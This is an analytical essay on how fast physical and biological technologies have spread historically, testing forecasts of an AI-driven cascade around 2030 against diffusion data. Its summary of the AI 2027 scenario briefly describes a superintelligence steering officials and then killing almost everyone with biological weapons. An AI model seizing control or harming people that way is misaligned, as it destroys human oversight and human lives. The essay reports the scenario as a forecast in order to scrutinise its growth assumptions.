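# How fast physical and biological technologies spread, and whether AI could bring a rapid cascade of them around 2030

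## What do diffusion, base rate and transformative scale mean?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first use to wide use among the people, firms or countries that could use it. Historians and economists have charted it for canals, steel furnaces, cars, vaccines and mobile phones. Most of the physical technologies they studied took decades to spread, though a few took only years. Some forecasters expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up research and manufacturing so much that many new machines, energy sources, crops and medicines reach large scale within a few years, around 2030. Judging such a forecast requires a common measure of speed, a set of past cases for comparison, and an agreed threshold for large scale.

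### From discovery to wide use

In the 1930s the economist Joseph Schumpeter separated invention, innovation and diffusion, and scholars of technology still do. Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates the three stages with the nuclear reactor. The invention came in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's experimental pile in Chicago showed that people could control a fission reaction. Innovation came in 1958, when a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate electricity commercially. Diffusion followed, and about forty years later more than a hundred reactors produced about 20% of US electricity.

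It helps to divide the development of machines and medicines into finer stages. First, a discovery establishes that some effect exists. A working prototype is a device, plant variety or compound that has used the effect to do its job at least once. Producers then bring out the first commercial product, and many technologies also need a regulator's approval. A new medicine needs it before its first sale, while a new machine tool may hardly need it at all. Producers then have to build factories, find suppliers and train workers, and the technology comes into wide use only after output has grown for some time. The stages overlap, since engineers go on redesigning a product long after its launch.

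How long a technology took to spread depends on which of these stages you count from and which you count to. In the case of solar power, physicists established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954. Grid-connected panels entered the German market in 1991. By 2009 they had reached "widespread commercialisation" there, by the measure that *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) applies to 13 technologies. Solar power therefore took 18 years from market entry, 55 years from the practical silicon cell, or about 130 years from the selenium work.

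The end point also varies between studies. Gross and colleagues stop counting when a technology first reaches 20% of its peak number in use. Where a market is still growing, they take the latest figure as the peak, so repeating the study after further growth would give a later date. By their measure, the car took 69 years in the United States, from the first vehicle with a combustion engine in 1885 to 1954, when Americans had a fifth as many vehicles as in 2014. Grubler gets 12 years for cars in the same country because he measures how quickly they replaced horses. Population growth and rising incomes lengthen the first figure but hardly affect the second. Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* (2020) summarises estimates from the International Energy Agency, which counts from the first prototype to 1% of the market in whichever country moves first, whereas many diffusion studies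 only start counting at 1%.

How fast a technology appears to spread also depends on whether one counts sales or what people already have. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) reports that every new car in the United States had a catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust, within a year of its regulated introduction. It took ten years for converters to reach 80% of the cars on the road. In Brazil, cars able to run on ethanol made up 90% of sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

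### The logistic curve

Plotted against time, the share of people or firms using a successful technology usually traces an S: a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

share in use = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year in which the technology reaches half of its final level, and k sets the steepness. "Share" means share of that final level, which may be well below 100% of people. One common explanation of the shape treats adoption like an epidemic. People take up a technology after hearing about it from users, so growth is slow while there are few users, and slow again when few non-users remain.

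The usual measure of speed is the spread time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. On a logistic curve, the ratio of the share in use to the share not yet in use equals exp(k(t − t0)), so it grows at the constant rate k. The ratio is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes ln 81 / k years, or about 4.4/k.

Early on, nearly everyone is a non-user, so the ratio and the share are almost the same number, and the share also grows at the rate k. It doubles every ln 2 / k years, or about 0.69/k. Dividing the spread time by this early doubling time gives about 6.3, whatever the technology.

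| Spread time | Early doubling time | Early annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 |
| 30 years | 4.7 years | 1.16 |
| 12 years | 1.9 years | 1.44 |
| 6.3 years | 1 year | 2 |
| 4 years | 7.6 months | 3 |

The annual multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A technology with a 30-year spread time grows by about 16% a year at first. One that starts by doubling every year has a spread time of about six years. To get a technology from 10% to 90% in four years, producers would have to start by tripling output every year.

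People who extend an early trend by eye tend to misjudge the middle of the curve. If a technology kept doubling from 10%, it would reach 90% after 3.2 doublings. The logistic curve takes exactly twice as long, because growth slows as fewer non-users remain. The start can also mislead, because going from 0.1% to 10% takes slightly longer than going from 10% to 90%. A technology that stands at 0.1% in December 2026 and doubles every year reaches 10% only in late 2033. A formative phase usually comes before this steady growth. In these years after the first commercial use, makers try out and improve designs while sales stay small and erratic.

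Some histories fit the logistic curve closely. Grubler's curve for American canals has a ceiling of about 4,000 miles, against a true maximum of 4,053, and a spread time of 31 years. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, looked at about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that diffusion is no longer logistic when one measures how intensively adopters use a technology as well as whether they have it. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, fitted curves to 120 historical cases and found that they level off more slowly than they rise. On the curve that fit his data best, the spread time is roughly 8.5 early doublings instead of 6.3, so the table above, if anything, understates how long fast starters take to spread. He also found an error in the other direction, because forecasters who fit an S-curve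 to early data tend to put the ceiling too low, and this bias can persist even when they have seen 30% of the curve. The logistic is therefore useful for checking whether a claimed speed is internally consistent, but it does not reliably predict where a young technology will stop.

The same arithmetic helps with a long-running dispute over the speed of energy transitions. The energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool collected cases in which countries changed fuels or equipment within a decade or so, challenging the common view that such transitions take several decades. Grubler and colleagues objected that he measured the time to reach 25% of the market, while older studies measured the time to reach 50%, and that this alone halved his times. On a logistic curve, that is right if the measurement starts at 10% of the market, but if it starts at 1%, the lower endpoint shortens the time by only about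 a quarter. They also objected that many of his cases come from countries that adopted late, after others had gone through the formative phase, which seems a stronger point. The working paper *The history and politics of energy transitions* argues that both sides are partly right and partly wrong.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls asking a colleague on a textbook project how similar teams had fared. The colleague estimated that 40% had failed and that those that finished took seven to ten years. A forecast about a technology also needs base rates for both the chance of success and the time to completion.

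Forecasters call this the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* contrasts it with the inside view of conventional forecasting, which works from the details of the particular project. Collins's *The outside view* quotes a passage in which Dan Lovallo and Kahneman describe the procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past efforts, finds the spread of their outcomes and places the new case within it.

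A forecaster then adjusts the base rate using evidence about the specific case. Suppose one in ten comparable products came into wide use within a decade of first sale, which gives odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster learns that a new product already costs less than the one it would replace, and judges that this was five times as common among past successes as among the rest. The odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. The estimate has more than tripled, but failure is still more likely. The claim that AI makes past rates irrelevant is a much larger adjustment of the same kind, so it needs correspondingly stronger evidence.

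The forecast depends heavily on which reference class the forecaster picks. A home battery could count as a consumer product or as power system equipment. Gross and colleagues report that the median time from invention to widespread use is 27 years for consumer and end-use products and 43 years for electricity generation technologies. Kahneman, in a conversation reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), says there is no single right class and suggests trying several. If their statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

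Lists of famous successes make a bad reference class because they leave out failed technologies. Grubler remarks that a realistic history of innovation "would consist mostly of nonstarters". Spark arresters, for example, would be unlikely to appear in a table of diffusion speeds. In the nineteenth century, American inventors took out more than a thousand patents on these devices, which were meant to stop sparks from wood-burning locomotives from setting fire to forests and towns. None solved the problem, which went away when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

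Careful studies have this gap too. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose technologies that had succeeded, so their overall median of 32 years describes how long successful technologies took, not how likely a new one is to succeed. Even a technology that works may spread in one place and stall in another. Grubler and colleagues note that households in China and Indonesia switched quickly to cleaner cooking, while many programmes in India had brought no comparable change. A list of *rapid* successes has a larger gap, because it omits slow successes as well as failures.

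### Transformative scale and cascade

Researchers have set the threshold for wide use at 10%, 20%, 25% and 50%, and they disagree about what the percentage should be measured against. Gross and colleagues chose 20% but say there is no right answer. They measure against the technology's own peak, so a product that fills a tiny niche counts as widespread.

Transformative scale has to mean more than that. The technology must be used widely enough to change how a large part of the economy, or of medicine, works. A workable test keeps the 20% threshold but applies it to the share of work a technology does in its field worldwide, counting only what is in use, not orders or announcements. The field must also make up at least 1% of world economic output. In medicine, the treatment must reach at least 20% of the people worldwide who could benefit from it, and the disease it treats must cause at least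 1% of the world's deaths. Robots that did a fifth of the world's factory labour would pass, as would a new kind of crop grown on a fifth of the world's farmland. A new alloy used in every racing bicycle would fail, because racing bicycles make up less than 1% of world output.

Here, a cascade means at least three technologies from at least two fields reaching transformative scale within five years, with each helping the next or all driven by one cause. The causal link matters because hundreds of technologies are spreading at any time, and some will reach that scale together by chance. Grubler describes such a link in his account of the car, whose growth depended on sheet steel, oil refining, pipelines, filling stations, paved roads and the assembly line. He calls such a group a technology cluster, and his clusters took decades to build up. For a cascade to happen by the end of 2030, its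 third technology would have to pass 20% within about four years of December 2026.

Other reasonable people would choose different numbers for all of these. The choice matters more when diffusion is slow. For a technology with a 30-year spread time, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% of the final level makes the date five and a half years earlier, and raising it to 50% makes the date nine and a half years later. For a technology that doubles every year at the start, the same changes make the date about one year earlier and two years later.

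## What do forecasts of rapid change around 2030 claim?

The boldest forecasts come from people who expect AI to overtake human researchers within a few years. Some of their claims are about invention, and others are about mass production or wide use. Most are conditional, counting the years from the arrival of some very capable AI, and forecasters disagree by decades about when that will be.

### AI 2027

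The most detailed of these forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in 2021 that, by the authors' account, correctly anticipated chatbots and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Lifland ranked first on the leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

The scenario has two endings. In the one where the US and China keep racing, by mid-2028 an American company has a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best human experts in every field. Officials almost always take its advice. New medicines arrive every week and pass through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faster than ever, though the authors still call the pace "excruciatingly slow". The FDA already approves roughly one new drug a week, so the authors presumably mean much better drugs, or many more candidates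 than approvals.

Both countries then set up special economic zones, where governments waive red tape and AI plans the new factories and laboratories. People do much of the early building, following the AI's instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make consumer goods and weapons, but most of the capacity is used to expand production. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty has ended, and new zones are opening around the world. In early 2030 the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

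The authors estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself, and faster while it can buy from the ordinary economy. They start from the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and assume that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast. They also compare a factory's weight with that of its yearly output. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year at two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, and they estimate that the plant weighs well under a million tons. A fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year.

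The weight comparison is weak evidence. A car plant assembles steel, batteries and chips made in other factories, and it doesn't make the presses and robots on its own production line. An economy that reproduces itself has to make all of these, along with the mines and power stations behind them. The forecast's answer is that human mines would supply the robot economy at first, and that superintelligences would have found new deposits by the time it outgrew them. The forecast also notes that some plants and insects double in weeks, so a doubling time of a year could be far too long an estimate.

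In the story, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold. The authors say the world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so the new doubling time would be about 7.6 months. Output would triple every year, which is how fast a technology with a four-year spread time grows at first.

Even tripling every year seems too slow for the scenario's last chapter. Output would rise from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to less than four million a month by early 2030. The zones would have built at most about 40 million robots by then, compared with more than a billion cars in the world today. Factories and solar panels would take up more room than the robots, but it is hard to see how all this could fill large parts of the ocean. The events of 2030 appear to require output to double in a matter of weeks, which the scenario says might happen "eventually".

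Kokotajlo and Lifland call the scenario "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely course of events, but their median dates for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost) are somewhat later. These views are consistent, because a forecaster who sees a long tail of slower outcomes can think a date is the most likely one while giving less than even odds of AGI arriving by then. They are more tentative about the factories than about the AI, and write that they are "very uncertain" about the speed of industrial conversion.

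### Robot output

Robotics 24/7's *Deloitte*, an article on the consultancy's predictions, puts sales of industrial robots at about 500,000 in 2026, not much higher than in previous years. To reach a million robots a month by December 2028, a rate of 12 million a year, monthly output would have to rise about 24-fold in two years, or nearly fivefold each year. Deloitte thinks advances in AI could lift sales to more than a million a year by 2030, which would require growth of only 19% a year.

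The scenario includes many kinds of robots, so industrial robots are a fairer starting point than humanoids, which are still rare. For humanoids alone, the required growth would be about 27-fold each year. The market research firm Berg Insight forecasts that humanoid shipments will rise from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007. Berg gives the growth rate as 63.7% a year, but its shipment figures imply about 70%. At a steady 70%, annual shipments would pass 12 million in 2039, about a decade after the zones in AI 2027 reach that level.

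*Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15bn by 2035* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2026) reports a lower forecast from the firm Interact Analysis, with just over 700,000 humanoids in 2035 and a commercial turning point in 2032. Steady growth on Berg's path would give about 1.8 million that year. Neither firm assumes that a superintelligence will redesign the robots and run the factories, so these forecasts can't refute the scenario, but they do show how much of its growth depends on that assumption.

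In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would sell for about $20,000 by 2030. Another question on the site asked when commercially available robots would be able to build a personal computer on their own, and the estimate was February 2030. Both events could happen while sales are still small.

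A third question is about numbers in use, and 23 forecasters put the chance at 40% that any country's armed forces would deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in an active conflict zone before 2031. The factories in AI 2027 would make 5,000 robots in less than four hours at the end of 2028.

### Compressed research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that AI would compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. That is a tenfold speed-up if 50 years become 5 and 100 become 10. Amodei also expects limits to keep progress from going much faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that he tells people who expect even wilder progress to "touch grass".

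The 5 to 10 years would begin only when AI amounts to what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. In a statement that the same authors quote, he said this could come by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If it came at the start of 2027, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2037. If it came at the end of 2030, they would end between 2035 and 2040. Even in the early case, the period would end one to six years after the end of 2030, although a full tenfold pace from January 2027 would still produce 40 years' worth of research by the end of 2030.

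Even if a laboratory made 40 years of discoveries in four years, most of its treatments could still be waiting for trials, approval or a factory. The compression claim therefore implies many more inventions by 2030, but leaves open how many people would be using them. AI 2027 goes further on this point, with cures for most diseases within about two years of superintelligence.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, extends the idea from biology to technology in general and describes a century of progress in a decade. AI 2027 "basically agree[s] with" Forethought's account of an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves.

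*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, quotes AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's argument that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than people could. A year or two into this process, she writes, they would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule). The passage gives no calendar date. If the process began in 2028, her estimate would put the first such technology in 2029 or 2030, and making it in bulk would be a further step.

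Epoch AI splits this argument into two claims. The first is that once AI does all AI research, it will quickly become far better than human experts, which Epoch finds quite plausible. The second is that enough such AIs could build these technologies within a couple of years, which assumes that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. Epoch thinks hardly anyone has tested this second claim. Forecasters have worked hard on how capable AI might become, but they rarely estimate how hard a particular machine is to build, even though a nuclear weapon, for example, is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work.

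As a remedy, it proposes picking one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimating how long they would need. It identifies only one public attempt, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour. It also treats comparisons with fast-breeding animals as weak evidence, because people can argue endlessly over which comparison is right. That objection applies to the comparison with insects in AI 2027.

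Such studies have precedents. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI uses this example to argue that engineers can foresee technologies far in advance through careful analysis, though it admits that it picked successful examples. The example also shows that proving a technology is possible may give little indication of when it will arrive. Cotra's claim requires the gap between that proof and the working technology to shrink from decades to a year or two, so the case for it has to rest on what the AIs would do in that time.

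### What expert panels expect

Larger groups of forecasters expect much slower change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

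One early question was what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in driverless cars, which need no human driver within the areas and conditions they are designed for. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. For 2030, the median expert forecast 20%, the median superforecaster 8% and the median member of the public 12%. The experts' figure implies that the share will a little more than double each year on average. Their median for 2027 was 7.3%, which implies that the share will triple or more each year until then and grow by about 40% a year afterward.

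In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he forecast a share of 2.2% for driverless cars in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. He looked at how other technologies had spread, judged that driverless cars were near the start of the steep part of the curve, and assumed their share would double every year. He suspects the experts give too little weight to physical and regulatory barriers, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with the rules in each. He also warns that a single flat year, perhaps after a serious accident, would change his forecast dramatically. On his assumptions, it would halve the 2030 figure to under 9%, close to the superforecasters' median.

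Even 20% would fall well short of transformative scale, because the question covers only ride-hailing in one country, and ride-hailing is a small part of road travel.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on AI in science and medicine in August and September 2025. The median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 25% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. A quarter of the experts said 50% or more, and another quarter said 10% or less. Superforecasters, who are usually less optimistic than the experts, said 45%. The question measures only a share of new drugs, so a high answer is compatible with slow change in medicine as a whole. AI could find half of new drugs without the total number rising, and older medicines would still fill most prescriptions.

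The panel and the scenario writers differ partly over when very capable AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

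The panel may be too cautious about AI itself. In the same survey, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecast was a rise from 1.5 hours, the level when the survey opened on 20 April, to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened. This is a reason to distrust the panel's AI dates, but a weaker reason to distrust its forecasts for hospitals or roads.

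LEAP also asks what would follow if AI advanced quickly. In its rapid scenario for 2030, AI does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. This is often misreported as a 23% chance that the scenario will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

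*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from June and July 2026, asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, which largely removes disagreement about when AI will advance. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. For 2050, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths a year if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The rapid case is an 80% fall over 27 years, or about 6% a year. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, because most deaths from these diseases occur where health systems are inadequate and incomes are low. Antibiotics already cure most cases of tuberculosis, so a new invention would not overcome these obstacles unless it were much cheaper or easier to deliver.

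Their forecast for life expectancy is also modest beside the claims about cures. They expect the US figure to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. The rapid case would add 16 years over a 77-year period, compared with about 13 years gained over the previous 77 without AI.

The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, up from about 2% in the past two decades. At 5% an economy doubles in 14 years. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more, which means doubling in about seven years. The robot zones double every year, which is far faster than either rate. So the panel and the scenario writers would still disagree if AI arrived early, because the panel expects very capable AI to have much less effect once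 it has to work through factories, clinics and governments.

### The claims side by side

Plain numbers in the growth column are annual multipliers. The starting points are the figures given above. A dash means that the forecast implies no particular growth rate.

| Technology and forecaster | Kind of claim | Claimed scale | Date | Growth implied | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology (Cotra) | Invention | First working technology | A year or two into the process | – | Vast population of superhuman AI agents |
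| Biology (Amodei) | Invention | 50–100 years of progress | 5–10 years after the AI arrives | Research about 10 times as fast | "Country of geniuses" in a data centre |
| Cures (AI 2027) | Invention, perhaps use | Most diseases | Late 2029 | – | Superintelligence by mid-2028 |
| General-purpose robot at about $20,000 (Metaculus) | Invention and price | On sale | By 2030 (74% chance) | – | None |
| Robots of all kinds (AI 2027) | Output | 1 million a month | End of 2028 | 4.9 | Superintelligence runs special zones |
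| Industrial robots (Deloitte) | Output | Over 1 million a year | 2030 | 1.19 | AI widens what robots can do |
| Humanoid robots (Berg Insight) | Output | 26 million a year | 2040 | 1.7 | None |
| Driverless ride-hailing (LEAP experts) | Use | 20% of US trips | 2030 | Just over 2 | None |
| AI-discovered drugs (LEAP experts) | Use | 25% of US sales of new drugs | 2040 | – | None |
| Control of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria (LEAP experts) | Use | Deaths down 80% on 2023 | 2050 | Deaths fall 6% a year | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |

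## How long have physical technologies usually taken to spread?

Most major inventions reached the average country decades after they first worked. The standard estimates come from a dataset by Comin and colleagues that records quantities such as steamship tonnage or the number of cars in each country each year. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used this dataset to estimate adoption lags, the times between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. The average lag was 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries.

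### How the shape of a curve reveals a date

Records often begin long after a country's first telephone or steamship, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date of arrival from the way use grew later. The equation they fit, given in a 2008 draft of the same paper, is:

log(use) = a + log(GDP) + b·t + c·[0.3·log(t − T) − 0.7·log(GDP per head)]

Here t is the year and T is the year of arrival, so the lag is T minus the year of invention. The constant a sets the curve's height and differs between countries. Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from US data, which they trust most, and apply them to every other country. The GDP terms account for larger and richer economies using more of almost everything.

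The curve bends because log(t − T) rises steeply just after arrival and then flattens, growing ten times as fast after five years as after fifty. If telephone growth is still slowing sharply in one country but has settled to a steady rate in another, the first country probably adopted telephones later.

Comin and Hobijn measure the adoption lag for steam and motor ships from the first US steamboat patent in 1788. The curves imply that these ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

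The method gave a usable date for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. Most of the other estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented, in some cases because the records start too late to show the bend.

Some of the dates that pass this test are still doubtful. The estimated adoption date for passenger railways in the United States is about 1882, half a century after the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad began carrying passengers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that their curves fit passenger railways and telegraphs worse than other technologies, because both later declined in the United States. Since the estimate can be decades away from the date of the first train, the lag is best read as a measure of how far a country's whole curve trails the invention.

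### The average country and the leaders

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends these estimates to wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. It is a background paper for a 2026 report on the spread of technology by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. The paper covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, with data up to 2023. The average lag is 41 years.

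The table compares the two sets of estimates, in years. Each US figure combines an average from the 2008 draft with the US difference from that average, also from the draft, so it may be off by a year because of rounding.

| Technology | Invention date used | All countries (Comin and Hobijn) | United States (Comin and Hobijn) | All countries (Fink and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 119 |
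| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 78 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 39 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 16 | 8 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The 45-year figure averages over all the countries with usable data, many of them poor, so it overstates the delay in leading countries. Across the 15 technologies in the 2008 draft, the US lag averages about 21 years, compared with 46 for all countries. The lag also ends when a technology arrives, before it is widely used, so it is wrong to quote the figure, as people often do, as the time a technology takes to spread. A country could have a lag of 15 years for cars and still need several decades before most households had one.

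Lags depend more on the technology than on the country. In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies directly explain 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain 18%. The choice of comparable technologies should therefore affect a forecast more than the choice of country.

Some countries have also shortened their lags. Japan's lag for steamships was only 5 years shorter than the world average, while other rich countries' lags were 50 years shorter. For oxygen steelmaking, a faster way of turning iron into steel, Japan was 5 years ahead of those countries. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt pre-1950 inventions, but they adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did. These cases offer some hope that good policy can speed up diffusion, though all of these countries were catching up with leaders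 who had already shown what worked.

### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can reach a country and remain rare there, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates both the adoption lag and the intensity of use for 25 technologies. The adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averages 42 years. Intensity of use is how much of the technology a country uses relative to its income, after adjusting for how late it arrived.

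In a 2013 version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer illustrate the difference with two pairs of countries. Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships runs 131 years behind Britain's, while Vietnam's curve for personal computers runs only 11 years behind the United States'. But the vertical gap is larger for computers. Relative to income, the United States had about five times as many computers as Vietnam, while Britain had about 2.5 times as much shipping as Indonesia.

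Across the whole sample, newer technologies also reached countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively countries used them widened. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country (a group that includes Japan) and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, the gap in intensity of use between Western and other countries widened by about 0.5% with each later year of invention. The average country used spinning machinery 83% as intensively as Western countries did, but cars only 27% and the internet 47%.

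Fink and colleagues find that this widening may have stopped. They estimate that developing countries use 3G mobile networks about as intensively as advanced countries do, and 4G networks 35% more intensively. But these figures measure how many people live within range of a signal, and someone within range may not own a phone. For older technologies, developing countries still lag well behind.

The 2013 version also models what happens when new technologies start to appear at a permanently higher rate, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. If lags and intensities stay at their estimated historical values, income takes about 120 years to move halfway to its new path, compared with 14 years in a standard growth model. This result would not hold if whatever sped up invention also sped up adoption.

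### What intensity does to extrapolation

Comin and colleagues found that diffusion departs from the logistic curve when it is measured by how intensively people use a technology, because use can keep growing after the last adopter has joined. Once every home has electricity, the share of connected homes can't rise, but households can keep using more electricity as they buy more lamps, refrigerators and air conditioners. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to electricity output would probably expect it to level off too soon.

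Extrapolating early growth can cause the opposite error, overestimating later adoption. The early growth rate is nearly constant on a logistic curve, but in Comin and Hobijn's equation the part of the growth rate that comes from the technology's newness starts to fall immediately, and halves between the second and fourth years after arrival. A technology that doubles in its second year may therefore fall far short of a forecast that it will double every year.

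Better curves reduce these errors but leave wide uncertainty. Wagenvoort built a forecasting method from his 120 historical cases and applied it to world solar power. His 90% range for annual output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a 36-fold difference.

### Energy and transport systems

Historians of energy and transport usually follow a technology in one country, or in the world as a whole, from early use to saturation, so their figures are closer to the time needed for wide use. Arnulf Grubler puts the spread time at 31 years for American canals and about 55 years for American railways.

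World energy supplies changed even more slowly. The energy historian Vaclav Smil dates each transition from when a fuel first supplied 5% of the world's energy. Coal passed that mark around 1840 and took about 60 years to reach 50%. Oil passed it in 1915 and took about as long to reach 40%. Natural gas passed it around 1930 and took 55 years to reach about 25%. Total energy use grew throughout, so the output of each fuel rose faster than its share.

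Larger systems have generally taken longer to spread. Charlie Wilson and his colleagues found that energy technologies that eventually reached a greater total capacity also took longer to grow. This is partly because large systems depend on other large systems. A railway needs land, bridges, steelworks, coal and trained crews, and a shortage of any of them can delay the line. Power stations and pipelines also last for decades, so owners have little reason to replace them early. Technologies made as many small units have tended to spread faster than those built as a few large ones, because manufacturers can make the small units in factories and learn from each batch.

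This growth follows a formative phase, which lasted about two decades on average for the energy technologies that Wilson and Nuno Bento studied. Engineers usually built small units at first and much larger ones only later. For example, early power stations served a few streets, and engineers worked on turbines and boilers for decades before building the giant plants of the mid-twentieth century.

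The WIPO estimates also show signs of formative phases. For solar power, even the fastest adopters had lags of about 30 years from the silicon cell of 1954. For electric cars, every lag was between 33 and 40 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although companies had sold electric cars around 1900. Both technologies were still too expensive or too limited almost everywhere, so a richer or better-run country could not have avoided most of the delay by copying another.

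### Why factories took decades to benefit from electricity

Factory electrification shows what can hold back a working technology. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and factory productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay.

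A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. Friction wasted much of the power, and the shafts had to turn even when only a few machines were working. Owners tended to build upwards to keep machines close to the engine, and they arranged the machines by how much power each needed.

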